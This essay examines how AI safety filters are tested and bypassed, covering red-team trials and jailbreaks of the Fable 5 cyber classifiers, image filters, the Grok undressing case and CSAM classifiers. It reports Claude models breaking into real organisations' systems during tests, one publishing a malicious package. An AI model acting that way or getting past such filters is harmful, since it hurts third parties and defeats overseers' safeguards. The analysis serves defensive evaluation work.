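Anthropic again used a probe followed by a text classifier when it released Fable 5, this time against computer attacks. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes how testers tried to make it complete realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

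According to the launch announcement, an external bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that effort went into attacking Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. In the public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. The filters were very similar to Fable 5's, with the same classifier but a probe trained on Opus 4.8's own activations. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. The private competition on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

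That is weak evidence, because when n independent tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is one in 667 here. Even the old pair of weapons classifiers, which had 18.7 serious failures per million attempts, would have none in 2,000 attempts about 96% of the time. This comparison is rough because a submission in the Fable 5 competition may represent more work than an attempt in the weapons trials. Participants also lacked the programming access that heavily automated attacks require. Anthropic lists both the small number of attempts and the lack of access among its own caveats.

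The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the final version of Fable 5's filters and got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks, and the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and were still trying when Fable 5 went on sale. The institute asked readers not to treat these times as a measure of the filters' relative strength, because its testers spent much of the time adapting their methods to long tasks.

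Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests and got no harmful answers. The institute succeeded on single questions within hours because its testers developed a jailbreak for this system. Developers can train a filter on every published attack, so blocking them all is a minimum requirement and a poor guide to how long the filter will withstand a skilled attacker.

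Automated attackers fall somewhere between a fixed list of attacks and a human expert, because they can change their approach when a filter blocks them. Anthropic built one from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without trained refusals and gave it up to 400 turns per task. With each model behind its usual filters, the attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of attack tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. This is probably the clearest evidence that Fable 5's filters were an advance, because Anthropic used the same attacker on all three models. But the tasks were short and simple, and Anthropic had trained the filters partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers.

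### Bypasses after release

The bypass Amazon's researchers found in June had consequences out of proportion to the harm it could do. After learning of it, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. After government approval on 26 June, a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

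Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common way to rate jailbreaks. It drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors.

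Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same output today would score 0 because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. By this rule, the Amazon bypass would probably also score 0, if Anthropic is right that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. The rule makes sense, but it gives a company an incentive to conclude that other models could have done the same.

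Outsiders have difficulty judging public claims of a bypass for the same reason. SecurityWeek journalist Kovacs reports that a researcher claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the researcher's examples, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Both findings may be correct, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

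Testers also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 before its release. Besides the work by Trajectory Labs, the contractor 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. On its own automated test, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5.

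None of these figures describes the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Results for one model's filter don't carry over to another's, because the policy, the probe and the main model's own refusals may differ.

### What red-teaming can't measure

A company runs these trials to learn whether people can get past its filter. The public has more reason to care whether the filter prevents attacks. As a rough estimate, the number of attacks a filter prevents is

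N × s × u

Here N is the number of people who would seriously try to use the model for an attack, s is the share of them whom the filter keeps from getting its help, and u is the amount by which that help would have raised each person's chance of success. If 50 people tried, the filter stopped 90% of them and the help was worth two percentage points, the filter would prevent about one attack. (These numbers are invented.)

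Red-teaming gives a rough idea of s, at least for the sort of attacker who enters a bounty programme, but no information about N. Attacks with such weapons are so rare that a year without one is not evidence that a filter works.

The value of u depends on what help an attacker could get elsewhere, such as from an open model with no filter. If that help is equally good, u is close to zero, and even a perfect filter on Claude prevents almost nothing. The weapons trials can't measure u because they compare each answer with one from an unprotected model, not with what the participant could have found elsewhere. A trial could measure it by giving one group the unprotected model and another group only open models and the internet, then comparing their plans.

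The trials also didn't include patient, state-backed attackers. Participants in the trial of the final weapons system found one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours. At that rate, a team of 20 working full time for a year, or about 36,000 hours, would find about 20. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single failure and assumes that the filter doesn't change. A state could also hire people more skilled than the average bounty hunter, like the experts who defeated the cascade, and would have no reason to report what they found.

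### Slow and costly

Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wants any that remain to be "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them at scale. It expected Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK institute's results are consistent with that for long tasks, but not for single questions, where its testers got past the filters within hours.

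This is a reasonable standard, and the weapons trials support it better than they support any claim of complete protection. The person who defeated the final weapons system reported spending 30 hours on it. That figure understates the effort a typical attacker would need, because other participants spent most of the 1,736 hours without producing a serious failure. Few people who want to hurt someone are also skilled at defeating classifiers, so a filter this hard to defeat would probably stop most of them.

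But only the first attacker has to put in the full effort. Once someone publishes a working technique, the next person needs only minutes, which is why the draft scale includes how easily others can obtain it. Publication also alerts the company, which can then retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did within weeks of the Amazon report. A jailbreak that a small group keeps secret and uses sparingly is more dangerous, because the company is unlikely to notice it.

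Delay also helps more against some kinds of harm than others. A criminal who needs a model's help throughout a series of computer attacks loses that help when the company repairs the filter, and the defenders can use the extra time to fix their systems. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need the jailbreak to work only once, and repairing the filter afterwards doesn't take the instructions back. The repair can still hinder that person if the work goes wrong, as laboratory work often does, and they have to come back with more questions.

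## Filters for generated images

A weapons filter checks text for information that a trained reader can recognize, while image filters mostly check for things such as nudity, gore, hateful symbols and real people's faces. A service can hold a picture back until a filter has checked all of it, which avoids the problems of scoring an unfinished answer. But a picture often doesn't show the facts that make it harmful, such as how old someone is or whether they agreed to appear in it.

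### The prompt, the upload and the result

When someone asks ChatGPT Images 2.5 for a picture, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy. If the request breaks the policy, the image model never receives it. This stops people who plainly ask for a prohibited image.

A monitoring model that reads both text and images then checks any picture the user has uploaded. OpenAI also analyses the upload together with the prompt to catch malicious edits, because each can look harmless alone. For example, "Put her in a bikini" is a normal instruction for a fashion sketch and a photograph of a colleague is a normal upload, but together they amount to a request for a sexualised picture of a woman who hasn't agreed to it. An exchange classifier solves the same problem in conversations by checking a question and its answer together.

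When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted all video uploads and any uploaded image of a realistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

The monitor examines the finished picture last. An attacker can disguise a prompt, but someone who wants a nude picture needs the result to look like one, so this check is often the easiest. Text inside a picture is harder to check. OpenAI tested whether its image models could answer questions about biology and computer security by drawing their reasoning and answers as text in an image. Neither model reached the level OpenAI treats as high-risk. The company still applies an image version of its biology policy to every input and output, since a picture could otherwise contain instructions that a text filter would have blocked.

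Developers without a system like this can use OpenAI's moderation service. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the service is free and reports whether the text or the picture triggered each category.

### Matching known images

Hash matching detects known illegal images by their fingerprints, or hashes. An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so image filters use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone resizes a picture or saves it again.

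One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. This gives a fingerprint of 64 bits. The distance between two fingerprints is the number of positions where they differ, so 10110010 and 10110110 are at a distance of 1. The filter reports a match when the distance is within a set limit. The moderation company Hive sells a tool of this kind, and Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains that it returns every matching image in the database with its distance from the new one. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

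The limit works like a classifier's threshold. Suppose a list has a million 64-bit fingerprints and the filter counts any distance up to 10 as a match. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, about 1% of innocent pictures would match the list by accident. With a limit of 4, the share falls to about 4 in 100 million. At that rate, a service that checked 4 billion images a week would get about 150 accidental matches. Working systems reduce accidental matches by using longer fingerprints, though real pictures are less varied than coin tosses, so more of them match by accident.

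Hash matching can't recognise a new image, because newly created material matches no existing hash by definition. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free moderation software, makes this point in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Hash matching is therefore of little use on an image generator's output, which is almost all new. It is useful on uploads, because it can stop someone from asking a model to alter a known abuse image.

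### Measuring distance from a forbidden concept

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a picture or a piece of text. The network is trained so that similar content gets vectors that point in similar directions. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, does this for pictures and phrases together, so software can measure how close a photograph's vector is to the vector for the word "nude".

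The best-known filter of this kind came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022. Its safety checker compared each finished picture u with a stored vector c for each forbidden concept:

cos(u, c) = (u · c) / (‖u‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions matter. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let the picture be u = (2, 1, 2) and the concept c = (1, 2, 2). Both have length 3, so

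cos(u, c) = (2 + 2 + 4) / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89

A second concept at (2, −2, 1) also has length 3, and its similarity to the picture is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.8, the checker would flag the picture for the first concept only. The similarity between a real picture and a phrase is usually much lower, and the thresholds in Stable Diffusion's checker were around 0.2.

If any concept passed its threshold, the user got a black rectangle. The software contained the vectors for the forbidden concepts but not the words they encoded. Rando, Paleka and colleagues recovered the words in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) and found that all 17 were about sexual content, so the checker ignored violence and gore. Three further concepts described young children, and a match with any of them made the checker stricter about the other 17. Users had no easy way to learn this. The *Model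 Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the research group that shared the checker, lists CLIP as the parent model but has "More information needed" in the fields for developer and licence.

An embedding check is fast because the service can compute the concept vectors once and reuse them for every picture. But it reduces each picture to a few similarity scores. A Renaissance Venus and pornography are both close to "nude", so an operator can't use that score to exempt museum art.

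Developers can improve on this by training a classifier on the embeddings instead of comparing them with single words. A second tool from Hive does this for child abuse images. It computes the embedding, permanently deletes the picture, and then classifies the embedding, so Hive never stores illegal material.

### Judges with a written policy

A vision-language model reads a picture and text together, so an operator can give it a policy and ask whether the picture breaks that policy. LlavaGuard, which Helff, Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way. Its standard policy has nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity and self-harm. LlavaGuard returns a rating, the category and a written reason. An operator can edit the policy, for example to allow nudity in art while still forbidding sexual content.

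Google's ShieldGemma 2 (2025) has 4 billion parameters and comes with policies on sexually explicit content, violence and dangerous content. It calculates its score in the same way as the text version. OpenAI trained its monitor, also a judge of this type, to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as the policy.

Running a judge model takes far more computation than computing a cosine similarity. This matters less for images than for text, because the judge processes each image only once. The greater concern is whether it was trained on suitable images. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), Qu, Shen and colleagues tested image classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories of harm. Classifiers trained only on real photographs tended to do worse on generated images. A filter's score on photographs therefore does not reliably predict its performance on an image generator's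 output.

### How many harmful pictures get through

OpenAI tested the whole system behind Images 2.5 on prompts its staff had designed to produce forbidden pictures. The next table gives results for Sunburst, one of the two models in that release. The last column is calculated from the others by assuming that every blocked request would have produced a harmful picture. Some would not have, so the column probably overstates how well the filter works.

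| Type of request | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown | Share of harmful results stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

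Most types of request usually produced a picture that broke no rule. But only a tenth of sexual requests did, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest, so users would notice the loss of the filters most with these requests. The filters did worst on wrongdoing, perhaps because it is harder to see; a forged receipt, for example, looks much like a real one.

The older Images 2.0 showed harmful pictures for 1.64% of the same prompts, compared with 1.09% for Sunburst. OpenAI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, either overall or in any category. The samples were small. The percentages for sexual requests are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with one harmful picture from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0. For extremism, Sunburst showed no harmful pictures, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as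 about 8%.

This test can't measure false alarms, because every prompt in it was an attempt to break the rules. A filter that blocked everything would have got a perfect score. OpenAI's card gives no false-positive rate for ordinary requests, which is a serious omission for a service with so many users. In *API Issue*, a developer reports asking for six pictures with the moderation setting on "low" and getting none, and says ChatGPT always produced them. If so, OpenAI's filters treated the same request differently in two products, but one complaint can't show how often that happens.

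OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The percentages above describe only the earlier version.

### A clinic, a museum and a photograph of a colleague

Suppose a nursing lecturer asks for a realistic picture of a breast examination. Hash matching finds nothing, because the picture is new. An embedding check will probably flag it, because its embedding is close to that of "nude" whatever the picture's purpose. A judge whose policy exempts medical teaching can allow it if the gloves, setting and pose make the purpose clear. For a close-up with no setting, the judge can infer the purpose only from the prompt, and anyone can claim to be a lecturer. Allowing the request still seems right in most cases, because a clinical picture of an invented adult does little harm.

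A nude painting is easier to judge in one way, because brushwork is recognisable. But a policy that allows nudity in paintings also has to address an oil-style picture of a naked living politician, which does the same harm as a photograph. Operators also have good reasons to set different rules. A museum's image tool would be little use if it blocked Titian's nudes, while a children's drawing app loses little by blocking all nudity.

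Edited photographs are the hardest images to filter. For example, someone might upload a picture of a woman in an office and ask for the same woman in swimwear on a beach. The result may contain nothing that the filter would block in a holiday photograph. The request is harmless if she made it herself and abusive if a colleague made it to humiliate her, but the two pictures could be identical. Better image recognition will not separate them, because the difference is in who asked and whether she agreed.

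An operator can still write a rule that doesn't depend on consent, such as refusing any edit that removes clothing from a photograph of a real person. The rule is unfair to people editing pictures of themselves and to shops that sell swimwear, but they lose only a convenience, while a victim may find a fake nude of herself passed around her workplace. The case for blocking widely is therefore much stronger here than for school biology.

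Age raises a similar difficulty. A filter can estimate it from a face, but may mistake a young-looking adult for a minor or a 16-year-old for an adult. OpenAI used stricter thresholds for content involving minors in Sora 2. Stricter thresholds wrongly flag more young-looking adults, which is easier to accept for sexual content than for a scene from a school play.

### The Grok case

In late 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* explains that users could type a prompt under any photo on the site and get a realistic altered version. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a very large number of such images, including images of children.

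The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those appeared to be women. These figures show how common sexualised pictures had become, but not how many were illegal, because swimwear is legal and some of the people may have asked for the pictures themselves.

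The results suggest which checks were missing or too weak. Users succeeded with simple, direct prompts, so a check on the prompt should have caught many of the requests. A check on the photograph and prompt together should have caught most of the others, because the photograph showed a real person and the prompt asked Grok to undress them. A check on the finished picture would have been the last chance to block it before Grok posted it publicly. None of these checks needed new technology. Stable Diffusion's checker already screened images for nudity in 2022, although it would have missed many pictures of people in underwear.

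Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had broken the Online Safety Act (Ofcom, 2026). A national restriction on Grok took effect in Malaysia the same day (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*). By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open.

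X made two other changes, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. It blocked such images in countries where they are illegal, and it limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Neither change makes a filter better at recognising abuse. A woman in a photograph is harmed just as much when the user lives in a country with weaker laws. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace and probably deters some of them, but those who pay can still use the tools.

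The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, then opened its own investigation, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports. On 26 January the European Commission announced another under the Digital Services Act. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This question is useful because regulators can answer it from a company's records, even when nobody can say how many harmful pictures a filter missed.

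The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that, even with the new safeguards in place, Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users stated that the subjects had not consented. A filter usually cannot tell whether a subject has consented, but these users had written in the prompt that the subjects had not, so a text classifier could have flagged the requests without analysing the images.

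In October 2026 Ofcom moved its investigation of X to the stage of deciding whether the company had met its legal duties. Ofcom can impose large fines or ask a court to disrupt a service. In September it had warned the whole technology industry that companies had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The British government's other response was a plan to ban "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, reports doubts about whether the ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok. The doubts are reasonable, because such a ban is simple to enforce against an app with no other use, but almost any image editor can undress someone if its developer adds no filter. A law aimed at Grok would have to require safeguards or punish the creation of such images.

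### Child sexual abuse material

Sexual images of children are illegal to possess in most countries, so a service that finds one can't simply block it. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The duty begins when a service learns of the material. The law doesn't require services to search for it, so one without a filter may have little to report.

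ROOST writes that a few companies make the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. An increase in reports can therefore mean that more companies have started looking for abuse, even if the amount of abuse hasn't changed.

OpenAI has for some time matched uploads against hashes of known child sexual abuse material from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools. It has also used Thorn's classifier to look for new material. OpenAI says its team reports every instance it finds. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five such classifiers were on sale, and the ones that companies disclosed using were overwhelmingly Thorn's and Google's.

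On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier, free to organisations it approves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that it is the first widely available classifier to signal separately whether an image may be AI-generated. Investigators need to know this because a real photograph means there may be a child to rescue. To get access, an organisation must have people to review flagged images and a way to report them to NCMEC. The requirement is sensible, because flagging an image doesn't protect children unless someone reviews it. But it also excludes small developers who have no such process, so ROOST connected the classifier to Coop, its free software for reviewing and reporting.

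OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Its flags would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. If the old tool made 100 flags and h of them were correct, the new one would make 52 flags with about h correct, raising precision from h/100 to h/52. The number of false flags would fall by at least 48%, and by more if many of the old flags were correct. People who review flagged images would have about half as many to look at.

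Results from early users are harder to compare. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. But a company may decide against a ban even when a flag is correct, and fal counted only the flags with the highest scores. The share of abusive images probably also differs between the two services, which strongly affects precision. A third company, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

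OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how it built and tested the classifier, which ROOST calls the first for a tool of this kind. The most troubling result in the card is a racial disparity. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss images in the first group.

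Rodriguez and colleagues argue, rightly it seems, that OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this and should now find the cause and fix it. Other companies' classifiers may be better or worse, but outsiders can't tell because those companies publish no such figures. A lower threshold would catch more images of Black children but would also wrongly flag more pictures of everyone. Using a different threshold for each group would require the filter to classify a child's race first. Better training data would be preferable, but OpenAI depends on others for it, since abuse images are illegal to hold without special arrangements. It trained and tested the classifier on restricted material from past cases, with NCMEC's help.

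The same law limits testing. A company can ask people to test whether a chatbot gives weapons instructions, but researchers may not generate sexual images of children to test an image model. They have to test the parts separately, for instance by checking whether the prompt filter blocks requests for such images and whether the classifier recognises old cases. ROOST notes that the new classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. It also relays OpenAI's call for shared, independent tests, which would have to run inside an organisation legally allowed to hold the images.

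A filter that combined a nudity detector with an age estimator would not need illegal training data, but it would predictably flag parents' photographs of a baby in the bath and miss abuse in which the child is clothed. Classifiers trained on real abuse images can learn to avoid these mistakes, which is the main argument for letting a few companies and charities work with such images.

Many American state laws predate generated images, and some may not clearly cover them. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* urges legislatures to include AI-generated and digitally altered material in their definitions of child sexual abuse material. The change would help prosecutors and give filter developers a clearer rule to train on. Today, a classifier that flags a wholly invented sexual image of a child applies the company's policy, but in some states it is less certain that the image is also illegal.

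## The case for filters as simple and easy to add

A company can put a filter on a model whose training it finished months ago. The argument for doing so, whether the model produces text or images, has five premises:

- The filter leaves the main model unchanged.
- Developers can update the filter faster than the model.
- Developers can test the filter on its own.
- Judging whether content is harmful is easier than producing it.
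- The filter makes different mistakes from the main model, so each catches some of what the other misses.

The argument is strongest for a company that runs the model on its own servers and wants to block content that is easy to recognise, and weakest for a model that anyone can download.

### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and they are good evidence that a filter can leave a model's abilities intact. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions that had no fallback.

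But an unchanged model keeps its dangerous abilities too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, object that safeguards added after training leave unwanted abilities in place, where a determined person can still get at them. Anyone who reaches the model by a route without a filter can also use those abilities.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a contractor's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded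 and ran.

The models had their usual safety training but ran without their classifiers, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying model could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. This is plausible, since Fable 5's classifiers at launch kept it from making any progress on the company's hacking tests. If so, a company that relies on a filter also has to control every copy of the model that runs without one, including those in its own test environments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also testing without its public safeguards when several of its models broke into Hugging Face.

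### The suspension of Fable 5

The best test of how fast a company can update a filter came three days after Fable 5's launch. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

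Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be the bypass Amazon's researchers had found. It had seen that bypass expose only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company argued that recalling every model with so narrow a bypass would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies. That seems right if every filter has narrow bypasses, as the red-team results suggest. This doesn't mean the government should ignore them, and Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and fair.

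By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic had trained and tested a new classifier without releasing a new main model. The next version of the main model, Fable 5.1, came out in September, twelve weeks after Fable 5. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster a filter is to add, because a new version contains far more than a safety fix, and a company could retrain a model's refusals in less time.

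Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. How much protection that gives depends on what happens when someone tries again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Repetition helps an attacker much less if the classifier gives the same verdict on every similar attempt. A hundred flags from one account would also be easy to notice. Anthropic says that in the few cases the classifier misses, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

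It is less clear that the classifier brought the model back. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) calls the new safeguards "US-approved", and Anthropic developed them in close contact with the government. But Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to help them run tests, and faster warnings about serious bypasses. The company's account doesn't give the government's reasons for lifting the controls.

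The quick fix also made the filter flag more harmless coding requests. The biology filter took several weeks to change, because Anthropic was trying to block less without letting dangerous requests through. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest a company can widen a filter faster than it can make one more precise.

The strongest objection to the claim about speed is that attackers can change their methods quickly too. Fast updates help only if a company is also good at detecting bypasses, because it can't fix one it doesn't know about. In this case, Amazon reported the bypass. When Anthropic introduced its weapons classifiers in 2025, it expected people to keep finding new jailbreaks and planned to improve the system rapidly in response.

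### Testing a filter on its own

Developers can run the old and new versions of a filter on the same stored conversations and compare the results. Outsiders can make similar comparisons. Harsh and colleagues compared 14 filters without attaching any of them to a chatbot. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update, and Anthropic reports that they found both versions "extraordinarily strong". A model's trained refusals are harder to test this way, because each new round of training may also change the model's other answers.

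A filter's score alone doesn't determine how much harm reaches users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter has 95% recall, so it misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the main model refuses 90% of those 50, it answers five. If the company attaches the same filter to a new model that refuses only half of them, that model answers 25, even though the filter's recall hasn't changed. The new model may also give more useful answers to the harmful requests it accepts.

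Tests of the filter alone also miss faults in the software around it, such as the one that sent users extra text after a flag in Anthropic's 2025 trials. These tests are a good way to check whether an update has made the filter worse, but a company has to test the filter, the model and the connecting software together to find out whether a service is safe.

### Judging and producing

A small classifier can usefully check the work of a much larger model because it can recognise harmful content without being able to produce it. Similarly, a chemist can recognise instructions for a nerve agent without knowing how to write them.

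The most general objection is mathematical. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from harmless ones.

The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that any are being sold, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that filters on today's chatbots fail often. It gives no miss rate for ordinary requests, and a plainly worded question about making a bomb is as easy to catch as before. It also concerns filters that work from outside the model, so it doesn't directly apply to a probe, which reads the model's activations.

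Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in which someone stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter catches everything, but it is weaker support for their broader conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model. Most operators want a filter that makes misuse rare and difficult, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

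A filter that is weaker than the model can miss things, but if it is equally powerful, the company could use it in place of the model and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. This dilemma is less serious in practice than it sounds, because a company can run a powerful filter on only the suspicious part of its traffic, as OpenAI does. A filter that returns only a verdict also can't give anyone instructions for a weapon, even if its judgement is poor.

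A more practical objection is that judging is easy only when the harm is visible in the text. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build in such cases. Their harder example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. To catch it, a filter would have to work out what the plan would do, which may be about as hard as writing the plan. In biology, the problem is identifying the user's purpose. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A filter can easily recognise the method, but the text doesn't show whether the person plans to make a vaccine.

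### Routes around the filter

Adding a filter is easy only if the company controls the model and everything that connects to it. Even then, a company that uses a probe has to train a new one for each new model.

A filter that runs as a separate service can be added to almost any model, but it can also fail while the model keeps running. The operator then has to choose between letting requests through unchecked and refusing them all. If the filter worked 99.9% of the time and the chatbot received a million requests a day, the choice would affect an average of about 1,000 requests a day. A homework helper might reasonably let them through, while a chatbot with Fable 5's biology skills should probably refuse them.

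The operator also has to cover every route to the model. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic was offering it through its own website, its coding and office tools, its developer platform and three outside cloud companies. If any of these had lacked a filter, anyone who found the gap could have used the model without that filter. Some gaps are deliberate. According to an Anthropic document on its safeguards, some users can reach models whose output the classifiers don't restrict.

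Anyone who downloads an open model's weights controls how it runs, and can delete any filter the developer released with it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, write that such classifiers "can simply be removed". In a July 2026 statement on open models, Anthropic said that it is very difficult to monitor how people use them and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Anthropic sells closed models and so benefits from this argument, but the technical point is correct.

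Filters can still be useful on open models. A school that runs an open model can add a free filter to restrict how its pupils use the model. The school could remove the filter but wants to keep it on, so the filter will work as well as it would on a closed model.

### Compared with changing the model

A developer who wants a safeguard to survive in an open model has to build it into the weights. The usual way is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but further training removes this safeguard cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200, and that Yang and colleagues undid a model's safety training with only about 100 examples.

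Closed models have a similar problem. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the service that lets customers train their own version of it, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. A separate text filter has an advantage here because it stays on the company's servers and doesn't change when a customer retrains the model.

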